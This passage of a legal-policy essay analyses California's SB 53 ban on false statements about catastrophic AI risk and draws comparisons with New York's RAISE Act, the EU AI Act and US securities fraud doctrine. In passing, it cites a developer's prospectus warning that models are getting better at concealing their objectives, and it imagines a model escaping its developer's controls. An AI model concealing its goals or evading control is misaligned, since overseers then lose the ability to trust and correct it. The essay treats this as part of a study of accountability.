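Suppose a developer gives its model one short multiple-choice quiz and sincerely concludes that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. The exception does not protect this developer because, although it acted in good faith, its conclusion was unreasonable. Another developer runs a respectable set of tests and publishes the low scores as proof that the model is below the threshold, while its senior staff privately believe that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. An outsider might find that conclusion reasonable, but the exception does not apply because the company did not believe it. If their claims are materially false, both companies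 have broken the law.

This is a sensible way to treat a company that could have found out the truth but preferred not to. The company may sincerely believe its claim, but a court could well find that belief unreasonable if the company avoided the obvious test. It is hard to decide how much testing is enough. A court would naturally look at what other developers do, and there are so few of them that together they could set a low standard.

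The exception also does not specify how much doubt is acceptable. A developer that sees a 40% chance that its model is above the threshold takes a risk if it states without qualification that the model is below it. Publishing the doubt with the conclusion would be safer, and regulators should want developers to do so.

The wording suggests that a court should judge a statement by what was reasonable when the developer made it. If Anthropic discovered next year that it had been wrong about Mythos 5.1, its original claim could still qualify for the exception, but the same claim in a new system card could not. SB 53 imposes no general duty to correct an old transparency report, and it does not settle whether leaving a discredited report online counts as making the statement again.

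The text also doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. Developers would have a reason to keep careful records of their doubts and decisions if the burden fell on them, but if it fell on the state, a company could benefit from not keeping records.

### A prohibition without a fine for smaller developers

The prohibition on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the section on civil penalties names only large ones. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, describes the penalty the same way. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million last year could therefore lie about its model's dangers without owing a civil penalty under SB 53.

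This could matter in practice because revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and a well-funded start-up may train a powerful model before it has much to sell. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory inside a rich company is not exempt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, notes that amendments had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In the same document, trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected that small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

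SB 53 also requires little disclosure from smaller frontier developers. They don't need a framework, and their transparency reports cover matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. They can lawfully say nothing about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not fine them if they make false or misleading statements about it.

The prohibition still has some force. SB 53 protects any frontier developer's safety staff when they report violations to the Attorney General. It also leaves other laws in place, so the Attorney General might use California's general unfair competition law, which covers business practices that another statute makes unlawful. But extending the penalty for false statements to all frontier developers would be better. It would add no paperwork for start-ups, which could avoid the fine by telling the truth or saying nothing.

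### How the bill changed

According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an early version of SB 53 barred developers from punishing employees who disclosed that the company had made false or misleading statements about its risk management. By July 2025, the bill directly prohibited developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk, and the Assembly committee extended the ban to statements about compliance with the developer's own safety protocol. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records further amendments on 2 and 5 September. The table compares the July draft, including the committee's changes, with the law that Governor Newsom signed.

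| | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable mistakes | Violations, with lower penalties | Exempt |
| A model reaches a threshold for the first time | Developer tells the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| Developer releases a model | It must say whether the model has reached a threshold | It must summarize its risk assessments and their results |
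| Outside testers | It must disclose their access, their independence and any limits on what they could say | It must summarize the extent of their involvement |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The committee's September analysis says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. For honest developers the most important change is the new exception. For everyone else, I would argue, it is

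 the loss of the two rules about thresholds. Under the July draft, a developer whose model had crossed a line would have had to say so or tell a plain lie. Under the enacted law, it can publish a summary of results that never gives a yes or no.

The enacted law is stricter than the July draft in one respect. The draft graded penalties by what the developer knew, and capped the fine for an unknowing violation at $100,000 even when lives were at risk. SB 53 has a single cap of $1 million, so the maximum fine is the same for a careless false statement as for a deliberate one.

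### What redactions and confidential reports hide

A developer may black out parts of the documents it publishes if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Redaction makes a false claim harder for outsiders to notice. If a developer reports in a system card that a model failed a weapons test but redacts the test, independent scientists can't point out that the test was too easy. The five-year rule at least preserves the evidence. The developer's explanation of the redaction can also be false, so a company that cites public safety to hide an embarrassing score risks a second violation.

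SB 53 does not give the Attorney General an express right to see the full version on request, though SB 1047 would have. The Attorney General would instead have to rely on general investigative powers or a lawsuit, and would first need some reason for suspicion.

The summaries about internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need the information, and they are exempt from California's public records law. A false statement in one of them still violates SB 53, because the prohibition also covers nonpublic statements. But the researchers, journalists and rival developers who might recognize it as false won't see it.

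The division of work within the state government adds to the problem, because only the Attorney General can sue, but the Office of Emergency Services holds the summaries. SB 53 lets the office share incident reports and employees' reports with other agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. If a developer told the office in confidence that an internal model may be above a threshold, but told the public that none of its models came close, the contradiction would be strong evidence. Yet the office's staff, the only officials able to spot it, might have no clear authority to send it to the Attorney General.

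### Which claims can be proved false

Even with full access to the evidence, some threshold claims are much easier to disprove than others. These four run from the easiest to the hardest:

| Claim | Evidence that would disprove it | What the developer can say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 55.8% on this test." | Test logs with a different number | Very little, if the logs are complete |
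| "We ran the tests our framework requires." | A required test with no record that anyone ran it | The framework did not clearly require that test |
| "The model does not reach the threshold." | A better test that the model passes, or internal documents that reach the opposite conclusion | The threshold calls for judgement, and ours was reasonable |
| "The risk is low." | Proof that the developer did not believe it, or had no basis for it | "Low" has no agreed meaning |

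A score is easy to check, but a developer can report it accurately and still mislead, for instance by running a test ten times and publishing only the lowest result. To show this, an investigator needs the records of all the runs, including the unpublished ones.

A company's claim to have run the required tests is easier to check when its framework is specific. If the framework requires biologists to test every new frontier model before release, the claim is false when no biologists did. But the company can nearly always say that it complied with a requirement to use expert input "where appropriate."

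If a developer claimed that its model was below the threshold, a later test may show that the model had the ability all along, but not that the developer was unreasonable to miss it. Testers often get more out of a model as they learn how to use it. The developer's own records are therefore likely to be more useful than a new test. If its safety team wrote that the model was above the threshold and the developer publicly reported that it was below, the case no longer depends on what "significantly" means.

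Events will rarely disprove a claim of low risk. Suppose that one developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's has a 1 in 20 chance. The first model would have a 99% chance of causing no catastrophe in a decade, and the second would have about a 60% chance. A court could therefore learn little from a decade without a catastrophe about which developer had been right to call its risk low.

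### Rewriting a vague claim

A developer can choose to make a claim that is easier to check. Take this invented example: "We tested the model extensively and believe there is a low risk that it could help someone make a biological weapon." A version that could be proved false might read:

> Between 3 and 21 August 2026, we ran all six biological tests in version 4 of our framework on the final model, with its safeguards switched off. In the largest test, 30 biology graduates using the model completed 1.3 times as many planning tasks as 30 who had only a search engine. Under our framework, a model crosses the threshold at 2.0 times. We ran no other biological tests on this version of the model, and nobody on the assessment team recorded a disagreement with our conclusion.

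Company records could contradict every sentence. The version number stops the developer from quietly switching to an easier framework, and the mention of safeguards rules out a test of the restricted product. The statement that there were no other tests prevents the developer from hiding a worse result. A single email from a dissenting scientist could disprove the last clause.

The rewrite leaves one matter of judgement, whether 2.0 was the right threshold, and readers can now debate that because they know the number. The developer could also redact the task descriptions without weakening the rest. SB 53 requires a summary of results, which should push developers some way towards this style, but the law doesn't require them to adopt it fully.

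### How other laws define the offence

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Assembly's version of the amendments, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's prohibitions and good-faith exception almost word for word. As in California, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, but New York allows a higher maximum for repeat violations.

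According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the original act prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. It also required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for someone else to repeat them. New York later dropped this requirement, which would have helped investigators prove what happened, but it also removed the need to prove that the developer knew its statement was false.

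Two other laws deal mainly with what companies tell officials. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The US federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a false statement about a material fact in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Individuals can go to prison for violating it, whereas SB 53 imposes a civil penalty on the company.

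| Law | Statements covered | Omissions | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Any statement by the developer about catastrophic risk, or by a large one about its framework | Only if they make a statement misleading | No intent required, but good-faith and reasonable statements are exempt |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Statements in or about required documents | Covered | Knowledge |
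| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information given to the Commission on request | Covered, as "incomplete" information | Intent or negligence |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Statements in federal matters | Concealment by a trick, scheme or device | Knowledge and willfulness |

If the developer that relied on one short quiz published its mistaken conclusion in a system card, it would violate SB 53, because its belief, though sincere, was unreasonable. It would not have violated the original RAISE Act, which required knowledge, or committed the federal crime. The EU's rule on supplying information would apply only if the developer repeated the claim in reply to a request from the Commission, and carelessness would then be enough for a violation.

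New York's law also has two advantages over California's outside the prohibition itself. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, and the Department of Financial Services can write rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that SB 53 gives no California agency broad rulemaking authority. New York's department might be able to require a standard form in which developers state each threshold, each test and a yes or no. New York's office can also share confidential risk summaries with other agencies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. DWT warns that both states' laws are likely targets of the federal campaign against state AI regulation.

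### Is SB 53 strong enough?

Critics can cite the Assembly committee, which concluded in September 2025 that SB 53's enforcement and penalties were much more lenient than those of SB 1047. The developer writes the standard, runs the tests and summarizes the results, and no auditor checks any of it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and the state's Department of Justice said it would need about $2 million a year in new funding for eight staff and outside consultants to do the work. (That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the final bill gave to the Office of Emergency Services.) The September amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who learns that a claim is false has less protection than an employee.

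Supporters answer that the law makes voluntary promises binding. A company that publishes a framework now has to follow it and tell the truth about doing so. The prohibition covers false and misleading statements in any setting and does not require proof of intent. Anthropic argued in its letter to the committee that without SB 53, developers with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Supporters can also point out that testing for dangerous capabilities is still immature, so a law that punished every mistaken conclusion would punish companies for the limits of the science.

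The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought SB 53 was already too harsh. They objected that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. This objection has some merit for a late report but less for a threshold claim, because a developer that could correct false claims without penalty could lie until someone noticed. SB 53 also already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the exception protects a developer that made an honest and reasonable mistake.

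The critics have the better case overall because SB 53 requires developers to say so little that could be false. The definition of the offence is not the problem, since the prohibition is broad and developers need only be honest and careful to qualify for the exception. The July draft required developers to state whether a model had reached a threshold and to include specific detail in their frameworks. Restoring those requirements would do more to expose false claims than any rewording of the prohibition.

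## What securities fraud law offers as a model

SB 53 doesn't define "materially" or specify how much testing a developer needs before it calls a model safe. US courts have spent decades on similar questions in securities law, which protects people who buy and sell shares, bonds and other investments. The central provision is Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US financial markets. It forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security, as well as omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading.

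### The elements of a claim

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove everything in the left-hand column.

| Rule 10b-5, private suit | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A false statement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading | Much the same, for statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's own framework |
| The falsehood was material | Required, but undefined |
| Scienter (intent or recklessness) | Not required, but good-faith and reasonable statements are exempt |
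| A connection with buying or selling a security | Not required |
| The investor relied on the statement | Not required |
| The investor lost money because of the falsehood | Not required |

The SEC can enforce Rule 10b-5 without proving reliance or loss, so California's Attorney General is in a position more like the SEC's than an investor's. SB 53 and Rule 10b-5 differ most on state of mind. The developer that sincerely relied on one short quiz could violate SB 53, but it would not violate Rule 10b-5 unless its carelessness was extreme enough to count as reckless. In this respect, SB 53 is closer to parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which the SEC can enforce by proving negligence.

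Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors must also set out facts supporting a strong inference of scienter before they can demand the company's documents. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. An investor challenging a threshold claim would rarely meet this standard without a leak or an official report.

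### Which falsehoods are material

The usual test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted the rest. A TSC shareholder complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about how much control National already had. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It rejected a looser test, which covered any fact a shareholder might consider important, partly because that test would lead companies to overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

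In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued Basic after selling their stock before a merger. The company had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who study AI risk already assess risks by these two factors.

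Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion announces that its model does not reach a threshold, and hides a test result suggesting that it might. If the result implies a 5% chance that the company will have to withdraw the model, and withdrawal would cut the company's value by a fifth, shareholders face an expected loss of $20 billion, or 1% of the company. A court would not apply this arithmetic so mechanically, but a reasonable investor would probably want to know about the test result.

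Whether a hidden result is material can depend on whether the reader is an investor. Suppose the result instead means a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so their expected loss is at most $2 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, which a court might call immaterial. The expected damage to everyone is $20 billion. A California court that borrows the *Basic* test should therefore replace the reasonable investor with a reasonable regulator or member of the public, because otherwise it would ignore most of the harm that SB 53 is about.

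### Sincere opinions that mislead

A claim that a model does not reach a threshold usually rests on judgement, so a developer could defend it as an opinion. The leading case on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

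The Court held that a pure opinion is a false statement of fact only if the speaker does not hold it. But even a sincere opinion can mislead by implying a basis that doesn't exist. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* quotes the example of a company that, "without having consulted a lawyer," says it believes it is obeying the law. This may mislead investors, who would assume that it had consulted one. JD Supra's *George Costanza and the Supreme Court* adds that investors can expect the opinion to fit the information the company has at the time.

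The statement "We believe our model does not reach CB-2" likewise implies that qualified people tested the model seriously. If the developer relied on one quiz and didn't mention it, the statement would be misleading. If the developer described the quiz, readers could judge the opinion for themselves, and under *Omnicare* the developer would probably not be liable even if the opinion turned out to be wrong.

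Developers don't have to disclose every doubt. In the Court's example, a company's opinion is not misleading just because it omits that one junior lawyer questioned a practice that six more senior colleagues had approved. A developer could probably also omit that one junior tester disagreed with an experienced team. Omitting that the head of the biology team thought the model was above the threshold would be much riskier.

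*Omnicare* also makes opinions hard for outsiders to challenge. According to Haynes Boone's *Omnicare Supreme Court Sets Liability Tests for Issuers Statements of Opinion*, an investor must identify particular facts about the inquiry the company made or failed to make, or about what it knew, rather than just allege that it lacked reasonable grounds. Regulators could make such challenges easier by requiring developers to list the tests behind each threshold claim. The omission of an expected test would be the kind of particular fact the Court required.

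### Half-truths and silence

Securities law treats a misleading half-truth differently from saying nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors argued that Macquarie had concealed how new international rules on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for one kind of fuel oil that its subsidiary stored, even though SEC rules required companies to discuss such trends. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even of information the company had a duty to disclose. They can sue only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

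A developer that publishes nothing about biological weapons is silent, while one that announces its model is below the threshold without mentioning that it tested a restricted version is telling a half-truth.

Selective reporting is harder to classify. Suppose a developer runs five tests, its model does alarmingly well on one, and its system card describes only the other four. If the card presents these as "the results of our biological testing", it implies there were no other tests, so the omission makes the statement a half-truth. If the card labels them "selected results", the developer has a better defence, though the card's claim that the model is below the threshold could still mislead.

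The ruling limits private suits more than government enforcement. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* notes that the SEC can still act when a company leaves required information out of its reports, and that investors may still sue over pure omissions under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. California's Attorney General can likewise seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a report SB 53 requires.

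### Puffery and forecasts

Courts also dismiss claims about puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three partners at the law firm Cooley, describes a suit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, in which the line between puffery and specific claims mattered. Cruise's executives had called its cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". Cruise argued that the phrases meant the same thing, but in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan disagreed. The court found that reasonable investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, so those statements could not support the suit. But an engineering body had defined Level 4, so the court could compare the cars with that definition.

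"Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery, but "Our model does not reach CB-2" is more like the Level 4 claim because CB-2 has a written definition. The more precise the threshold, the harder it is for a developer to call its claim puffery. The comparison is imperfect because an outside body defined Level 4, while Anthropic defined CB-2 itself.

Pao and colleagues advise companies that plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements because it is harder to measure against a standard. That is sensible advice for a client trying to avoid lawsuits, but a regulator that wants to check threshold claims needs statements it can measure. It should therefore require developers to name the threshold.

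The 1995 Act gave companies sued by private investors a separate defence for predictions, called the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a prediction if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Several appeals courts have held that adequate warnings protect a prediction even if the speaker knew it was false.

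Securities law's safe harbour for forecasts could cover the statement "We do not expect our next model to reach the threshold", but not "Our model does not reach the threshold", which is about the present. SB 53 offers developers less protection. It requires both good faith and a reasonable basis, and a developer that disbelieves its own forecast is not protected even if it includes warnings.

The safe harbour does not apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. A court would have to decide whether he made this promise in connection with the offering,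 and whether investors could rely on anything so general. A promise to delay any model that crosses a named threshold until it passes a named test would be much easier to enforce.

### What supports the prohibition

Rule 10b-5 would catch little fraud by itself. It depends on five other parts of securities law, which produce checkable statements and give people reasons to check them.

Listed companies must file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a report within four business days of many important events (Form 8-K), so they can't always withhold bad news.

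The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful. Executives who have signed will also find it harder to claim that nobody told them about a problem.

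Independent accountants audit the annual accounts and, at larger companies, the internal controls. A public board inspects the accountants. Investors can sue as a group, and their lawyers take a share of any settlement, which gives them a financial reason to look for lies. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2023, it awarded one whistleblower $279 million.

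California's law has one of these supports in full and part of another:

| Support | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory filings | Yes: frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and confidential risk summaries |
| Certification by named executives | No |
| Independent audits | No |
| Private suits over false statements | No |
| Help for whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, but no awards |

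Certification would be the easiest to add. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. For a threshold claim, the head of safety could certify the list of tests, and the chief executive could certify that the public claim matches the safety team's conclusion. Connecticut's SB 5, as Pao and colleagues describe it, takes a smaller step by requiring large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. Executives who received a summary would find it hard to deny knowing what it said.

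Whistleblower awards would be harder to copy while penalties are low. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower who received 30% of the penalty for one false claim would get at most $300,000. An employee of a leading developer may own stock worth many times that.

### How much fraud the system misses

Even with all five supports, securities law seems to miss most fraud. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how much it misses. Researchers normally see only the frauds that someone uncovers, so the three economists looked for an event that had suddenly made detection more likely.

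Dyck and colleagues used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, and journalists, investors and officials were also suspicious of these companies. The researchers compared how often frauds that began before the collapse were exposed at these companies and at similar companies with other auditors. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, the difference would show how much ordinary scrutiny misses. Suppose that investigators exposed fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of the other companies. At least 9% of each group would then have committed fraud, so ordinary scrutiny would have found at most a third of the fraud at the other companies.

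The economists found that about one third of frauds are detected. They estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%, and that fraud destroys about 1.6% of the value of US shares each year. Their detection rate is an upper limit, because they assumed that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If some of those frauds stayed hidden, the true rate is lower. The estimate also depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. The economists found little sign that they were, but critics may reasonably question this because Andersen audited Enron.

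With a one-in-three chance of detection, a penalty must be at least three times the gain to deter a lie, or $600 million for the developer that gains $200 million from a false claim. The detection rate would probably be lower for threshold claims under current law. Financial fraud tends to leave traces, such as missing cash or fake customers, and it often collapses when the company runs out of money. Nothing comparable exposes a false safety claim if nobody misuses the model.

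*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) examined who uncovered fraud in 216 cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators revealed 13% each. In healthcare, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees revealed 41%, against 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so awards may not explain the whole gap. But these figures suggest that a law relying only on officials and auditors would miss many of the people most likely to find a lie.

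Securities law may still deter fraud. Without it, far more than 10% of companies might commit fraud each year, and the detection rate doesn't measure how often executives decided against lying.

### Securities cases about AI

The SEC has already brought cases over false claims about AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto paid no fine, in part because of its poor finances. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the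 shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

All of these defendants were accused of making their AI sound more capable than it was. A developer that falsely denies that its model has crossed a danger threshold makes its AI sound less capable, at least in that respect. The legal test is the same, but the evidence would be harder to get. An investigator could disprove Presto's claim by counting the orders that people handled, but no such count would show whether a model could help build a weapon.

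Private suits are becoming more common too. Pao and colleagues cite a count by Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% on 2024 and 129% on 2023. Those percentages imply roughly 15 cases in 2024 and seven in 2023, so most of the increase came in 2024.

### When a safety report contradicts a prospectus

Pao and colleagues warn of what they call dual misrepresentation risk. New AI laws make developers produce detailed records for regulators. If a company tells its investors something that conflicts with those records, it could face claims under both the AI law and securities law.

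In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. State and federal rules required Cruise to report what had happened, but the public learned the full story only after California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's permit. When investors sued, the court compared the two accounts and found the gaps large enough for claims of falsity and scienter to proceed.

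A confidential summary under SB 53 could support the same two claims against a developer that told its investors something different. But investors would first have to learn that the summary existed and differed from what they had been told. In the Cruise case, a regulator's public action led to that discovery. Such a discovery is less likely under SB 53 because the summaries are confidential.

Some contradictions will be less obvious. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose transparency report describes an incident reporting system for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the system covers every product customers have built on those models. The report's writer and the chief executive may both have meant to be accurate. Pao and colleagues recommend that companies send all statements about AI through one review process and check for words like "all" and "fully".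 Regulators should welcome most of this advice, because a company that checks its statements against its records will make fewer false ones.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus is a useful test. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its own filing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities that should be restricted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned it may become less able to measure how well its models' behaviour matches its intentions, because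 the models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

These warnings do not contradict Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, because a company can believe a claim and admit that its methods are fallible. But they do bear on how confidently such a claim should be stated. If a system card presented a conclusion about a model as certain and the prospectus presented it as a judgement call, a lawyer would point out the discrepancy.

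The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus instead downplays the danger quite a lot because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. A difference in tone is weak evidence of fraud, but it could support a claim if investors found that Anthropic had told its staff a specific risk was likely and told investors it was remote.

Long lists of warnings also protect the company that writes them, but a warning that something "could" happen may mislead if it has already happened. A federal appeals court applied this principle in 2021 to Alphabet, Google's parent, which had repeated its general warnings about data security after discovering a software flaw that exposed users' information. Likewise, an AI developer could not rely on a warning to investors that its models might escape its controls if one already had.

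### AI developers on the stock market

Until recently, the main safety-focused developers were private companies, so most of the reporting rules did not apply to them. In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues saw this as a major obstacle to using securities law. That has partly changed. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on Nasdaq in November, raising a record $81.3 billion. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, put Anthropic's value after the first day's opening at around $2 trillion. Meta and Google's parent company have been listed for years. OpenAI remains private and has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

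Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability* explains that Section 11 makes a company strictly liable for material falsehoods in its registration statement. Investors who buy Anthropic's shares would therefore not have to prove scienter, as they would under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 is also stricter than SB 53, because even an honest mistake in a threshold claim there could make the company liable, unless it had framed the claim as an opinion.

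The ban on securities fraud also covers private companies that sell shares, as the Nate case shows, so it applies to OpenAI, which is trying to raise up to $20 billion. But OpenAI has no continuing duty to report.

Strauss and colleagues want to build AI oversight on these duties. They propose five steps:

- The SEC would publish guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material.
- Companies would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, as they have reported cyberattacks since 2023.
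- Each annual report would explain how the company uses AI, who oversees it and how it manages the risks.
- The SEC would keep prosecuting false claims about AI.
- Congress would reverse changes made by the JOBS Act of 2012, which let companies stay private with up to 2,000 recorded shareholders instead of 500.

The last step would matter most for developers like OpenAI. It would count each investor behind a special-purpose fund, where the whole fund now counts as one shareholder, and narrow the exemption for employees who own shares.

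Strauss and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that current reports are inadequate. They collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A small AI model rated the tone of those with readable text and classed about two-thirds as positive. The filings rarely mentioned safety. Automated tone ratings are rough, but companies evidently use the form mostly to announce good news. Strauss and colleagues also argue that the 2023 rule on cyberattacks made reporting quicker and reports easier to compare, which suggests that a dedicated AI item could help.

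The proposal has a serious weakness for threshold claims because a report would depend on consequences for the business, not on "an abstract AI capability". Its supporters present this as a strength. OpenAI's delay of Astra might have required a report because it held up a product. But if a developer found a dangerous ability in an internal model, added no safeguards and delayed nothing, the finding might not affect its customers or earnings. The developer that ignored the danger could then have less to report than the one that responded to it. A safety law needs a trigger based on the capability itself, and SEC reports could be a useful addition.

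### Who has a loss to sue over

The same difficulty affects private suits. When investors discover a lie, the share price usually falls, which injures them and roughly measures the injury. People endangered by a false threshold claim have no such loss to show. A developer could release a model capable of helping someone make a weapon, and millions of people would face a risk without losing any money unless someone used it. By then a lawsuit would come too late, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

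In a securities law blog post, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's "Judgment Day"?* (2026), Meredith Ervine asks who could sue after an extinction. She also searched filings for warnings about AI's effects on society and found that companies mostly described these effects as a threat to their own reputations. This is reasonable because filings are written for investors, who want to know what might happen to their shares.

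Investors may gain from a developer's false claim. If the claim brings in $200 million, shareholders are richer until someone finds out, and those who sell before then keep their profits. Shareholders can later sue over the fall in the share price, but the company pays the settlement, so much of the money comes from other shareholders. Such a suit gives executives a reason to avoid being caught, but the people who were in danger receive nothing.

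SB 53 avoids the problem because its penalty does not depend on anyone's loss. But it gives only the Attorney General's office a reason to look for false claims, whereas many law firms search company reports for signs of securities fraud. If anyone could sue over a false safety claim, more people would look for them, but some would bring weak cases in the hope of a quick settlement. The False Claims Act, the federal law behind many of the healthcare cases, offers a more selective model. It lets a person with evidence of fraud against the government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, even if that person has lost nothing.

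## Organising audits that can catch a false claim

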